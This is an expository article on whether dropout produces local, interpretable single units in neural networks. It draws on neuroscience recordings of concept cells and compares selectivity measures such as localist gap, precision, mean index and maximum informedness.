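# Dropout, local codes and the interpretability of single hidden units in neural networks

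## Hidden units, kinds of code and the question about dropout

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through layers of simple calculating units. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of the hidden units at every training step, so that the remaining units have to produce the output without them. Researchers introduced it in 2012 to make networks more accurate on examples that were not in their training data.

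Dropout may also have a side effect. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, found that heavy dropout in small networks was associated with more hidden units that respond to a single category. If such a unit is active for buses and silent for everything else, the obvious interpretation is that it stands for "bus", and people could interpret a network full of such units one unit at a time. Whether they could trust these interpretations depends on how each unit responds to untested inputs and how the rest of the network uses its output.

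Most researchers have abandoned the old approach of reading single units. According to *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a single unit can mix several meanings and the readings did not carry over from one study to the next, so the field began reading a second model trained on the activity of the first. But reading units directly requires no second model, and it identifies parts of the network that an investigator can remove to see what they do. A training method that produced cleaner units would make the older approach worth revisiting.

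### What a hidden unit computes

In a feed-forward network, the simplest kind, numbers move in one direction, from the input through one or more hidden layers to the output. Each hidden unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and then a = f(z)

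The result, a, is the unit's activation. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and the bias −1. Then z is 1.5. A rectified linear function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged, gives an activation of 1.5. A sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, gives about 0.82.

That one number is all that can be read from a hidden unit, which much of the literature calls a neuron. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with the correct answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The designer fixes the number of layers and units but not the features that the network must learn, as Martin (2021) notes in the doctoral thesis *Selectivity in Neural Networks*. To find out what a unit responds to, researchers therefore have to record its activation over many inputs and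 look for a pattern.

### Local, sparse and distributed codes

The table shows three ways for a layer of six units to code six items. Each group of digits gives the states of units 1 to 6 in order, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

| Item | Local code | Sparse code | Dense distributed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| dog | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |
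| bus | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| tram | 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 0 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| oak | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 1 1 |
| fern | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 1 1 |

In a local code, each item has its own unit. *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* (Földiák, 2002) compares this to a computer keyboard, where each key stands for one character. The test is stricter for real categories, which contain many examples. A unit is a local code for cats only if its activation separates every picture of a cat from every picture of anything else, so a single exception disqualifies it.

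The right-hand column is a distributed code. Each item activates many units, and each unit helps represent many items. Unit 1 is active for the cat, the dog and the oak, so its activity alone doesn't identify the item. *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?* (Vankov and Bowers, 2017) gives the usual conclusion that nobody can identify what a single unit in such a code stands for. Martin thinks this overstates the case, and the table partly supports him, because an active unit 1 rules out the bus, the tram and the fern.

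In a sparse code, few units are active for any one item. In the middle column, two of the six units are active for each item. That is a high proportion for a sparse code; a layer of 1,000 units might have 20 active for each item. But no unit in that column is local. Unit 1 is active for both the cat and the bus, so an observer also has to look at unit 6 or unit 2 to know which is present. The same holds for the other five units.

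Sparse codes are easily mistaken for local ones because the two properties are related. In *Sparse coding*, Földiák and Endres (2008) distinguish sparseness, which depends on the fraction of units active for one item, from selectivity, which depends on the fraction of items that activate one unit. If units are simply on or off, the two fractions have the same average because both count the same 1s, which in the middle column are 12 out of a possible 36. But these averages don't show whether the two items that share a unit are related. To illustrate this, Földiák imagines a code that picks a random set of units for each item, and another, equally sparse, in which each unit stands for a meaningful property. The middle column is like the random code. A unit active for the bus and the tram would fill just as many cells as one of its units, but would mean "vehicle".

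How to classify the vehicle unit depends partly on the definition of a local code. The unit is a local code for the category of vehicles, but not for buses or trams. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, requires only that a localist unit have a meaning on its own, whatever the other units are doing, and he allows several units to have the same meaning. By that definition, a unit for the letter T is localist even though it responds to thousands of words.

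Local codes are easy to read, but they can represent few items. Six on-off units can represent six items with a local code, 15 if each item uses a different pair, and 64 if every pattern is allowed. Overlap between patterns is also useful. In the right-hand column, the cat and the dog share units 1 and 2, so whatever the next layer associates with cats carries over in part to dogs, which doesn't happen in the local column.

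Unit 1 of the sparse code is also polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, where a feature is any property of the input that the network represents. A monosemantic unit responds to only one feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offer superposition as an explanation for polysemantic units. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, or pattern of activity across the units, and letting the patterns overlap slightly.

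The "superposition catastrophe" is an older, separate idea about representing several items at once. In the network with the sparse code, a picture of a cat and an oak together activates units 1, 2, 3 and 6. Units 1 and 2 are also the code for a bus, so the active units no longer show which objects the picture contains.

### How dropout works

Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) describe the full procedure in *Dropout*. They use p for the share of units that stay on, so the dropout rate, the share turned off, is 1 − p.

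1. For each training example, the procedure draws a random 0 or 1 for every hidden unit. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a 0 comes up half the time. This list of numbers is the mask.
2. It multiplies each unit's activation by the unit's number in the mask. Units with a 0 pass nothing on, and the next layer works with what is left.
3. It computes the error of this thinned network and adjusts only the weights that took part.
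4. It draws a fresh mask for the next example, and the missing units come back into play.

After training, the random masks stop and the network uses all its units, so each layer receives input from more units than it did during training. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a unit with an activation of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3 contributed 6 half the time and 0 the other half during training, an average of 3. Multiplying the weight by the share of units kept, here one half, makes the unit contribute 3 every time. A second method achieves the same effect by dividing the surviving activations by the share kept during training and leaving the final weights unchanged. At a dropout rate of 0.9, this multiplies each surviving activation by ten.

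A layer of n units has 2ⁿ possible masks, so a layer of six units has 64. All the thinned networks share one set of weights, and the full network with rescaled weights approximates the average of their predictions.

Dropout was meant to combat overfitting, in which a network does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), the paper that introduced dropout, attributes part of the problem to units that help only when several other specific units are present. Such groups can fit the training data closely but fail on new data. Under dropout, no unit can rely on particular partners, because any of them may be missing. Srivastava and colleagues compare this with conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each have a better chance than one plot that needs fifty. At a dropout rate of 0.5, a group of five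 units that must all be present stays intact under one mask in 32, so at least one of ten such groups stays intact about 27% of the time. A single group of fifty stays intact about once in 10¹⁵ masks.

Srivastava and colleagues expect the units of a layer to keep doing different things under dropout, although training could conceivably produce many copies of each unit as insurance. They consider copying a poor solution for the same reason that repeating a message is a poor way to protect it on a noisy line. Copying does work well when failures are rare. Földiák calculates that two copies of a unit with 99% reliability give 99.99%. At a dropout rate of 0.5, though, both copies are missing a quarter of the time.

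The purpose of dropout doesn't require a unit to respond to only one category. A unit that detects vertical edges is useful alongside many different sets of other units, and it will respond to buses, oaks and door frames. If dropout does produce local codes, that needs a separate explanation.

### Selectivity, generalisation and ablation

Generalisation is a network's accuracy on data it did not train on. Researchers measure it by testing the trained network on data they held back. Selectivity is how strongly one unit's response favours one category over the others. There are several measures of selectivity, and they do not always agree. Each gives a score for every pairing of unit and category, so a network with 1,000 hidden units and ten categories has 10,000 selectivity scores but one test accuracy.

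The selectivity of single units and the network's ability to generalise can each change without the other. Someone could add a perfectly selective unit to a trained network and set its outgoing weights to zero. The network would gain a local code but classify every picture as before. Elhage and colleagues describe a more thorough change. In a layer with no activation function, one can mix the units' activations by an invertible matrix M and undo the mixing with M⁻¹ in the weights that follow. The output stays the same for every input, and so does generalisation, but the individual units now respond to quite different things. On this argument, interpreting single units makes sense only where something about the network makes their directions special, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. An activation function applied to each unit separately does this. Dropout is another candidate,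 because it masks single units rather than mixtures of them.

Selectivity and generalisation might still be correlated in practice. Gale and colleagues leave open whether local codes increase in networks that generalise well or are a symptom of too much training.

Ablation is the removal of a unit from a trained network to see what changes. The investigator fixes the unit's output at zero or some other value, reruns the test data and compares the results. It resembles dropout, except that the network can't adjust its weights afterwards. The results can be misleading. If a second unit carries the same information, removing the first may change nothing even though the network was relying on it. A crude replacement value may also do damage that has little to do with the unit's role. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) warns, for similar reasons, that a single ablation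 can understate or overstate what a component does.

### Three claims inside the word "interpretable"

Gale and colleagues call a unit interpretable if its activation gives correct and useful information about the category of the input. Other writers mean more by the word, and people who argue about interpretable units often treat three different claims as one.

In the weakest sense, a hidden unit is interpretable if someone can describe its response. An investigator collects the inputs that excite the unit most and labels it with what they have in common. Such labels are easy to produce but can be wrong. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cartons but is labeled "cat" because cats often sit in cartons.

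A stronger claim is that the description predicts the unit's response to new inputs. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) argue that a good explanation covers both the inputs that produce a high activation and those that do not, and that it should be tested on data that was not used to produce it. They imagine a unit that is shown pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and is active only for the dogs and the cat. The label "animal" fits every picture that activates the unit, but it is a bad label because it also predicts activity for the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. The label "dog" is too narrow because it misses the cat.

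A unit's label can also fit the original pictures and fail on new ones. Gale and colleagues warn of a network that learns "blue sky implies tanks". If every tank in the training photographs is under a blue sky, and nothing else is, a unit that detects blue sky looks like a perfect tank unit until someone tests the network on a photograph of a tank in the rain.

A further claim is that the network uses the unit in the way described. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish what a unit encodes from what the network uses, and they propose a test. Suppose a language model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", and one of its units supposedly represents years. The researcher runs the model on a different year, records the unit's value, and then reruns the original sentence with that value in place of the unit's own.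 If the model takes the year from this unit, its answer should change to fit the other year. Recording activations cannot replace this test, because a unit's influence also depends on its outgoing weights, which, as Martin points out, cannot be inferred from its activation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that a good deal of research implies that a model has a concept after showing only that some measurement predicts a label.

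Ablation alone cannot show that a unit's label describes its role in the network. Removing the "bus" unit may well harm the network's performance, but if the network gets worse at recognizing cats, the unit matters in some way other than the one its label suggests.

All three claims are needed to conclude that dropout makes interpretations of single units more trustworthy. More local codes would make units easier to describe, since a unit that responds to one category needs only a short label, but those labels might hold only for the training pictures. If the labels also predicted responses to new pictures, a unit's response would indicate what is in a picture, which is enough for some purposes. Someone who wants to know why the network called a picture a tank, or who plans to change its behaviour by changing the unit, also needs the claim that the network uses the unit. Dropout gives a particular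 reason to doubt that claim, because it trains the network to work when any given unit is missing.

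## Recordings from single neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists were interpreting single cells long before anyone tried to interpret hidden units. They record a neuron's electrical activity while a person or an animal looks at pictures, and try to work out what the neuron responds to. The best-known human recordings come from people with epilepsy. When drugs fail to control the seizures, surgeons may implant electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more to find where the seizures start, and some patients take part in experiments during that time. Many of these electrodes sit in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories.

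### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) tested eight such patients in 21 sessions. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures had produced a response in any cell, then showed three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things, mixed with others, for a total of about 89. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time, and the patient pressed a key to indicate whether it showed a human face.

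The electrodes picked up 993 signals, of which 343 came from single neurons and 650 from small groups of neurons that the researchers could not separate. They counted a response only if the activity rose more than five standard deviations above its resting level and included at least two spikes, the electrical pulses that neurons send. By this standard, 132 signals responded to at least one picture. On average, these responded to only 2.8% of the pictures. For 51 of them, the response held across different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object.

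One of the 51 was a neuron in the left hippocampus of a patient who saw 87 pictures, seven of which showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. The neuron fired for all seven and was almost silent for the rest, including pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name, which has no visual features in common with a face. Eight of the 132 signals responded in this way to both a person and the person's name.

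The researchers gave each cell a score, which is 1 if a threshold on its response separates every picture of the person from all the others, and about 0.5 if the cell does no better than chance. The Aniston neuron scored 1.00, so it meets the definition of a local code for these 87 pictures, provided that pictures of her with Pitt are not counted as pictures of her. The median score for the 51 cells was 0.94, so at least half of them do not meet the definition.

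Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one neuron per person. Eight of the 51 neurons responded to two different people or things, and the pictures covered a tiny part of what a patient can recognise. The researchers also thought it suspicious that effective pictures were so easy to find. A rough calculation supports their suspicion. If a patient can recognise 20,000 things and each neuron responds to only one, 94 random pictures should produce about five responses among 993 neurons. They found 132, although they had improved their chances by choosing famous and familiar subjects.

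### How many untested things would the cell respond to?

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this suspicion into an estimate. Let a be the share of all the things a person can recognise to which a given cell responds. The researchers show S things and the cell responds to s of them. If every value of a was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability density of a after the test:

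f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

Here C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from S. For a cell that responds to one of the 100 pictures shown, the density is highest at a = 1%, and about 95% of the probability lies below 4.6%. For someone who can recognise 20,000 things, 1% is 200. A cell that responds to 200 things has a 37% chance of responding to exactly one of 100 random pictures, compared with 0.5% for a cell that responds to a single thing.

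An estimate from one striking cell would be biased, because researchers pay attention to the cells that respond. Waydo and colleagues therefore used whole sessions, including the silent cells, and considered both how many cells responded and how many pictures produced a response. They analysed 1,425 signals from 34 sessions with 11 patients. The mean estimate of a was 0.54% at a threshold of five standard deviations and 1.2% at a looser threshold of three. They concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, 0.54% means that each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons, so a typical object would activate around five million.

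The model assumes that all cells share the same value of a, which is doubtful. With a at 0.54%, it predicts 15.9 responsive signals in a typical session, but the researchers found an average of 7.9. The number of effective pictures fits better, with 17.9 predicted and 16.4 found. Waydo and colleagues consider the overall agreement very good, but the gap suggests that the responses come from fewer cells, each responding to more pictures than the model expects. When they left out half of the unresponsive cells, the estimate rose to 0.9%. Other biases inflate the estimate. A set of fine wires in the hippocampus has 120 to 140 neurons within range, yet researchers usually identify only one to five, because most of the others stay silent. For this reason, and because patients saw mainly familiar things, Waydo and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound.

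The same arithmetic applies to hidden units. If a unit stays inactive for n randomly chosen inputs from outside its category, its true response rate to such inputs could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. An investigator can easily run 10,000 pictures through a network, which lowers this limit to 0.03%, far below what hospital recordings can achieve. But the limit applies only to the kinds of input tested, so testing a unit on ten categories does not show whether it responds to an eleventh.

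### Grandmother cells or a sparse distributed code

A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that stands for one particular person or thing, such as one's grandmother. According to Quian Quiroga's *Gnostic cells in the 21st century*, William James called such neurons pontifical cells, Jerzy Konorski called them gnostic cells and Horace Barlow called them cardinal cells. Most neuroscientists rejected the idea, but Bowers (2009), in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells*, argued that recordings from single neurons fit it.

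Bowers defends a less extreme version of the grandmother cell theory than the name suggests. Many neurons may code for the same person, so the death of one does no harm. The theory covers only familiar things, as Bowers repeats in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, so it doesn't require a spare neuron for every face a person might one day meet. A neuron may also respond to several things while coding for only one. Bowers illustrates this with a model of reading that has one unit per word. The input "blur" strongly activates the unit for "blur" and partly activates the unit for "blue", because the two words share letters. The "blue" unit responds to both words, but its connections make it code only for "blue".

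Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, reply that a sparse distributed code predicts the same recordings. In such a code each neuron helps represent perhaps a hundred things out of tens of thousands, so an experimenter with 90 pictures will usually find that a given neuron responds to one of them or none. They mention a study of monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to a single face out of 27. That neuron might also have responded to some of the faces the monkey did not see, although a defender of local codes can suppose that the other 849 neurons stand for those faces. An experimenter would have to test a neuron on everything to establish that it responds to only one thing.

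The two sides also disagree about what Waydo and colleagues' estimate means. By Plaut and McClelland's account, Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things might all be the same person. Plaut and McClelland answer that the estimate counts distinct things. If each neuron responded to only one thing, a would equal one divided by the number of things the system represents. Since a is at least 0.2%, the system could represent at most 500 things, and people recognise far more than that. This is a good argument if the neurons represent everything the person knows. Waydo and colleagues also consider the possibility that the neurons signal which things are recent or familiar. The system might then track only a few hundred things at a time, and a neuron might respond to just one or a few of them. The cells could then still be highly selective, but they would be a poor model of a permanent grandmother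 cell.

Plaut and McClelland's deeper objection is that "one thing" has no clear meaning. People recognise a slice of toast they have never seen, so a local unit for toast has to stand for a class. But there are many kinds of bread and ways of toasting it, and any unit that covers them all will miss differences that sometimes matter. If each slice has its own unit instead, recognising a new slice depends on the units for many old slices, which amounts to a distributed code. The problem is smaller for artificial networks that sort pictures into labelled categories, because the labels determine what the experimenter counts as one thing, although they don't determine which features the network learns.

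One way to separate the theories could be to test the same neuron with a much wider range of people and things. Bowers's theory allows weak responses to similar things, whereas a sparse distributed code should produce more and more strong responses to unrelated things as the range grows. Eight signals in the 2005 recordings responded to two people or things. They seem to support the distributed code, but only two of them came from single neurons. The other six may each have come from two neighbouring neurons that each responded to one person or thing.

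The other observation requires an intervention. In the reading model, deleting the unit for "time" removes only the model's knowledge that "time" is a word. If the brain works in this way, silencing every neuron that responds to Jennifer Aniston should remove a patient's knowledge of her and of nobody else. If the brain uses a sparse distributed code, it should also damage the patient's knowledge of many unrelated things that share some of those neurons. This test would require silencing millions of scattered neurons in a patient.

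### Concept cells in recent recordings

Researchers now usually call these neurons concept cells. It was unclear whether they respond to a person regardless of the situation or to a person in a particular situation. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings of 737 signals from the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients who learned and then retold four short stories. Two stories involved one person and two involved another, each in a different setting. In one, the patient runs into the actor Jackie Chan at a waterfall.

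While the patients were learning the stories, 33 signals responded more to one person or place than to the other. Only one of the 33 also changed its response with the story. None of the other 704 signals distinguished between the stories at this stage. A statistical decoder that used all the signals in a session identified the person 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Rey and colleagues strengthened this null result by also testing for equivalence, and in at least 95% of cases the responses to the two stories were statistically equivalent. In rats and monkeys, by contrast, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the surroundings or the task changes.

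Because these responses are stable, a label such as "Jackie Chan" is more credible: it predicts the neuron's behaviour in new circumstances. But each session compared only two people or places, so the results do not show how many others would activate the same neuron.

A label can also be incomplete in ways that an observer would not guess. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a neuron that fired for pictures of the actor Mr. T and for his written name. It also fired for Dolph Lundgren but not for Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in the *Rocky* films. They attribute this to the patient's own associations. Concept cells can acquire such associations quickly. In an experiment they review, patients learned to pair two unrelated items, and some neurons that had responded to one began to respond to the other. In about half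 of these cases, the new response came as quickly as the old one, which suggests that the neuron itself had changed rather than merely reacting to a memory of the first item.

A rival explanation for some of these responses is that the neurons respond to people who look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study behind this explanation showed each picture only once and used a loose threshold of two standard deviations, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the responses to single people came after 438 milliseconds, too late for visual perception. Quian Quiroga led the original recordings and has a stake in the dispute, but the objection about the threshold is easy to understand, because random fluctuations will often exceed two standard deviations when there are many neurons and pictures.

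### Lesions and stimulation

Recordings alone cannot show what a neuron contributes to behaviour. A neuron can respond very precisely to Jennifer Aniston without being one of those that allow the patient to recognise her. Evidence from brain damage suggests that recognition does not require concept cells. In the best-known case, surgeons treated a patient known as H.M. for epilepsy by removing the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. He could no longer form new memories, but by Arruda and Quian Quiroga's account he performed about as well as other people on tests of perception and general knowledge. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had acknowledged in 2005 that patients with such damage generally see pictures normally. This evidence weakens the case for grandmother cells, because Bowers's theory concerns the recognition of words, faces and objects.

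General knowledge depends more on a neighbouring region, the anterior temporal lobe. When experimenters briefly disrupt it in healthy people with magnetic pulses, performance on tests of meaning gets worse but other abilities do not. But the pulses, like the surgery, affect whole regions, so these experiments can't isolate the role of the region's selective neurons.

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) passed a weak current through small clusters of face-selective neurons while monkeys judged whether noisy pictures showed a face. The current made the monkeys more likely to choose "face". This links face-selective neurons to decisions about faces, but the experiment stimulated groups of neurons rather than single cells, and it tested a broad category rather than recognition of a particular individual.

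### Sparse codes and mixed selectivity in the cortex

Barlow argued in 1972 that the higher stages of sensory processing represent the world with as few active neurons as possible, each of which carries a lot of information. Olshausen and Field (1996) showed that a similar principle could explain the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Their model reconstructs a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns φᵢ, with weights aᵢ, and learns the patterns by reducing a cost. In one version, the cost is

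Σ (patch − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so the model does best when it describes each patch with a few patterns. After training on natural scenes, the patterns resembled short edges at particular positions and angles, which are much the same features that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to.

In this case, pressure on a code to be sparse produced units that people can describe, but they were edge detectors rather than local codes for objects. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* reports that a model of this type can even become less sparse as it learns, despite this pressure.

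Cells selective for objects appear further along the visual pathway, but they are a minority. Booth and Rolls (1998) put ten plastic objects in monkeys' cages to familiarise the animals with them, then recorded neurons in the temporal visual cortex while showing four views of each object. Most of the visual neurons responded to some views of some objects, and a small subset responded to every view of one or more objects. Waydo and colleagues cite an average response rate of about 33% of stimuli for neurons in a nearby area of the monkey's temporal cortex, compared with less than 1% in the human medial temporal lobe. Plaut and McClelland expect such variation. In their view, tasks in which similar inputs need similar outputs favour overlapping codes, while learning arbitrary facts favours sparse ones, because overlap would make new memories interfere with old ones.

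Some neurons respond in ways that no short label describes. A cell has mixed selectivity if its response to a combination of things differs from the sum of their separate effects. Such cells make some tasks much easier for the part of the brain that reads the code. Suppose an animal has to press a key if it sees a face during task 1 or a house during task 2. Cell A is active for faces, cell B is active during task 1, and cell C, which has mixed selectivity, is active only for a face during task 1.

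| Picture and task | A | B | C | −A − B + 2C | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, task 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Press |
| Face, task 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Wait |
| House, task 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Wait |
| House, task 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Press |

A simple readout, which adds up weighted activity and compares the total with a threshold, can solve the task with all three cells. The weights in the table work with a threshold of −0.5. With only A and B, no weights work, even though these two cells, which are easy to label, contain all the information. If their weights are v and w, then v + w and 0 both have to exceed the threshold, while v and w each have to stay below it. The first pair would then add up to more than twice the threshold and the second pair to less, which is impossible because both pairs add up to v + w.

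Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found many cells with mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Together, these cells let a simple readout divide up the experimental conditions in far more ways than cells with pure selectivity could. This advantage shrank on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the monkeys relied on it. Cell C has a simple label, but most of the recorded cells responded to many combinations to different degrees. The human recordings by Rey and colleagues show hardly any such mixing, perhaps because the hippocampus has a different function or because learning four stories does not require it. The table gives a reason to expect that training artificial networks on some tasks will favor units that are hard to interpret.

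### The superposition catastrophe as an explanation

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) proposed that the cortex would need selective neurons because short-term memory has to hold several items at once. Overlapping codes would then run into the superposition catastrophe, which a separate unit for each item would avoid. If the proposal is correct, a network should learn more selective units when it has to hold more items.

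They tested this on recurrent networks, in which the hidden units also receive their own earlier activity as input, so information from one step remains available at the next. In the design Martin describes, a network with 200 hidden units received a list of one, three, five or seven made-up three-letter words, one word at a time, and then had to activate the output units for all of them at once. The vocabulary contained either 30 or 300 words. Bowers and colleagues called a unit localist if its activation for one word, or for all words with a given letter, differed from its activation for every other word by more than half of the possible range.

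The results fitted the proposal. With the small vocabulary, the networks learned units for whole words, and the number of these units rose with the length of the list. In the hardest version, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a unit of their own. With the large vocabulary, which had more words than the network had hidden units, the networks learned units for letters instead. They learned no letter units after training on single words, an average of six after training on lists of three, and 28 after training on lists of five or seven.

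Martin points out two weaknesses. The networks correctly recalled only about 20% of the longest lists from the large vocabulary, so many of the letter units came from networks that had not solved the task. Bowers and colleagues also measured the units' responses only to single words, so they could not establish that a unit for the letter "n" still responds to "n" in the middle of a list.

A follow-up by Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?* (2015), complicated the theory. They trained similar networks to recall lists in order and then tested them on new words. Networks trained on 300 words recalled new words very well and had units for single letters. Networks trained on 30 words failed on new words. By Martin's account, these networks had no localist units, yet they recalled lists of familiar words, so they had evidently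 avoided the superposition catastrophe in some other way. In the networks that had letter units, removing one reduced accuracy on words with its letter by 25% on average. Most of the accuracy remained, so other units must have carried information about the letter too.

Martin then tried to reproduce the 2014 result with the same task and number of hidden units, training 40 networks in each of three experiments. None of the trained networks contained a unit that met the original standard, so Martin lowered the required gap to a tenth of the range for words and accepted any gap for letters. List length had no significant effect on the number of units that met this lower standard, even though longer lists were harder to learn. Vocabulary size did have an effect, but for letters it was the reverse of the original finding, as networks trained on the small vocabulary had more letter units. One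 experiment used long short-term memory units, a more powerful type of recurrent unit with gates that control what it stores. These networks got 98% of the longest lists from the large vocabulary entirely right, and none of their units met even the lower standard for words.

The most awkward result was that untrained networks could have almost as many word-selective units as trained ones. With starting weights drawn at random between −1 and 1, as in the 2014 study, untrained networks had between 35 and 42 word-selective units for the small vocabulary, and trained networks had between 40 and 45. The most selective unit in all of Martin's experiments, with a gap of 0.498, was in an untrained network. With smaller starting weights, untrained networks had fewer word-selective units for the small vocabulary, between 13 and 16 under one method of drawing the weights and fewer than one on average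 under another.

Letter units also appeared in untrained networks. Martin calculated that the three words with a given letter would by chance all rank at the top or all at the bottom of a unit's responses in about one unit in 2,000. For 30 letters and 200 units, this gives about three letter units per network, but the untrained networks had between 22 and 29. The calculation treats the words as unrelated, whereas words that share a letter activate some of the same input units. A hidden unit that happens to have large weights from those inputs will respond strongly to all three words even without training.

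Martin's experiments do not refute the 2014 study, because Martin could not reproduce its training. Networks with the original settings failed to learn the task in the newer software, and the networks that succeeded used a different method for adjusting the weights. The effect reported in 2014 may be real but depend on the original settings. Martin's experiments do establish that networks can hold several words at once without strongly selective units, and that a moderately selective unit may be left over from the random starting weights. To credit dropout with producing selective units, an experimenter therefore has to compare the trained network with the same network before training, and with one trained from the same starting weights without dropout.

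## How selectivity is measured, and why the measures disagree

Researchers who compare networks trained with and without dropout also have to decide which units count as selective. There are several measures of selectivity, and a unit can score near the maximum on one and zero or less on another.

### Four measures

Each measure compares a unit's activations for the images in one category, A, with its activations for all other images. Researchers usually compute the score for every category and report the highest.

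The strictest measure is the localist gap, the lowest activation inside the category minus the highest activation outside it:

gap = min(A) − max(not A)

If the gap is positive, some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and the unit is a local code for A. Most studies also require a minimum gap. Martin notes that Bowers's group used minimums of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in different papers, and Gale and colleagues used 0.05 in their 2018 study of dropout. The minimum matters most when each category has only one member, such as a single word, because almost every unit then has a positive gap for whichever word activates it most. With 50 examples of a category among 500 unrelated inputs, a positive gap is practically impossible by chance.

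Precision considers only the n images that activate the unit most:

precision = (number of those n images that belong to A) / n

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, in *Object detectors emerge in deep scene CNNs* (2015), showed people the 60 images that activated each unit most, and called the unit an object detector if more than 75% of those images showed the same thing. Later studies use the dataset's labels instead of human judges. Martin sets the number of top-activating images to the number of images in the category, or to the number that activate the unit at all if that is smaller.

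Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted an index from neuroscience that compares averages:

mean index = (μ_A − μ_notA) / (μ_A + μ_notA)

Here μ_A is the unit's mean activation for the category with the highest mean, and μ_notA is its mean activation for everything else. The index is 0 if all categories have the same mean and 1 if the unit responds to only one category. At 0.5, the category's mean is three times the mean of the rest, and at 0.8 it is nine times. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a unit never responds.

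Martin proposes a fourth measure, maximum informedness. For any threshold t,

informedness(t) = (share of A above t) + (share of not A at or below t) − 1

The researcher tries every threshold and keeps the highest score. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means that no threshold does better than guessing. Martin calls the measure "max-info" for short, but it is unrelated to mutual information, the quantity from information theory.

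### A worked example

Suppose we test a unit on 100 images, ten from each of ten classes. Its activation is 0.6 for all ten images of class A, 1.0 for six images from other classes, and 0 for the remaining 84. The mean is 0.6 for class A and 6/90, or 0.067, for the other 90 images, so the mean index is (0.6 − 0.067) / (0.6 + 0.067) = 0.8, a high selectivity score. The localist gap, however, is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, because the six images that activate the unit most strongly all come from other classes.

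The ten strongest images are these six and four from class A, so precision in Martin's version is 0.4. A threshold just below 0.6 includes all of class A and excludes 84 of the other 90 images, so maximum informedness is 1 + 0.93 − 1 = 0.93. The table compares this unit with three others tested on the same images.

| Activation | Localist gap | Precision | Mean index | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
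| 0.6 for class A, 1.0 for six other images, 0 for the rest | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 for one image of class A, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 for class A, 0.8 for the rest | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
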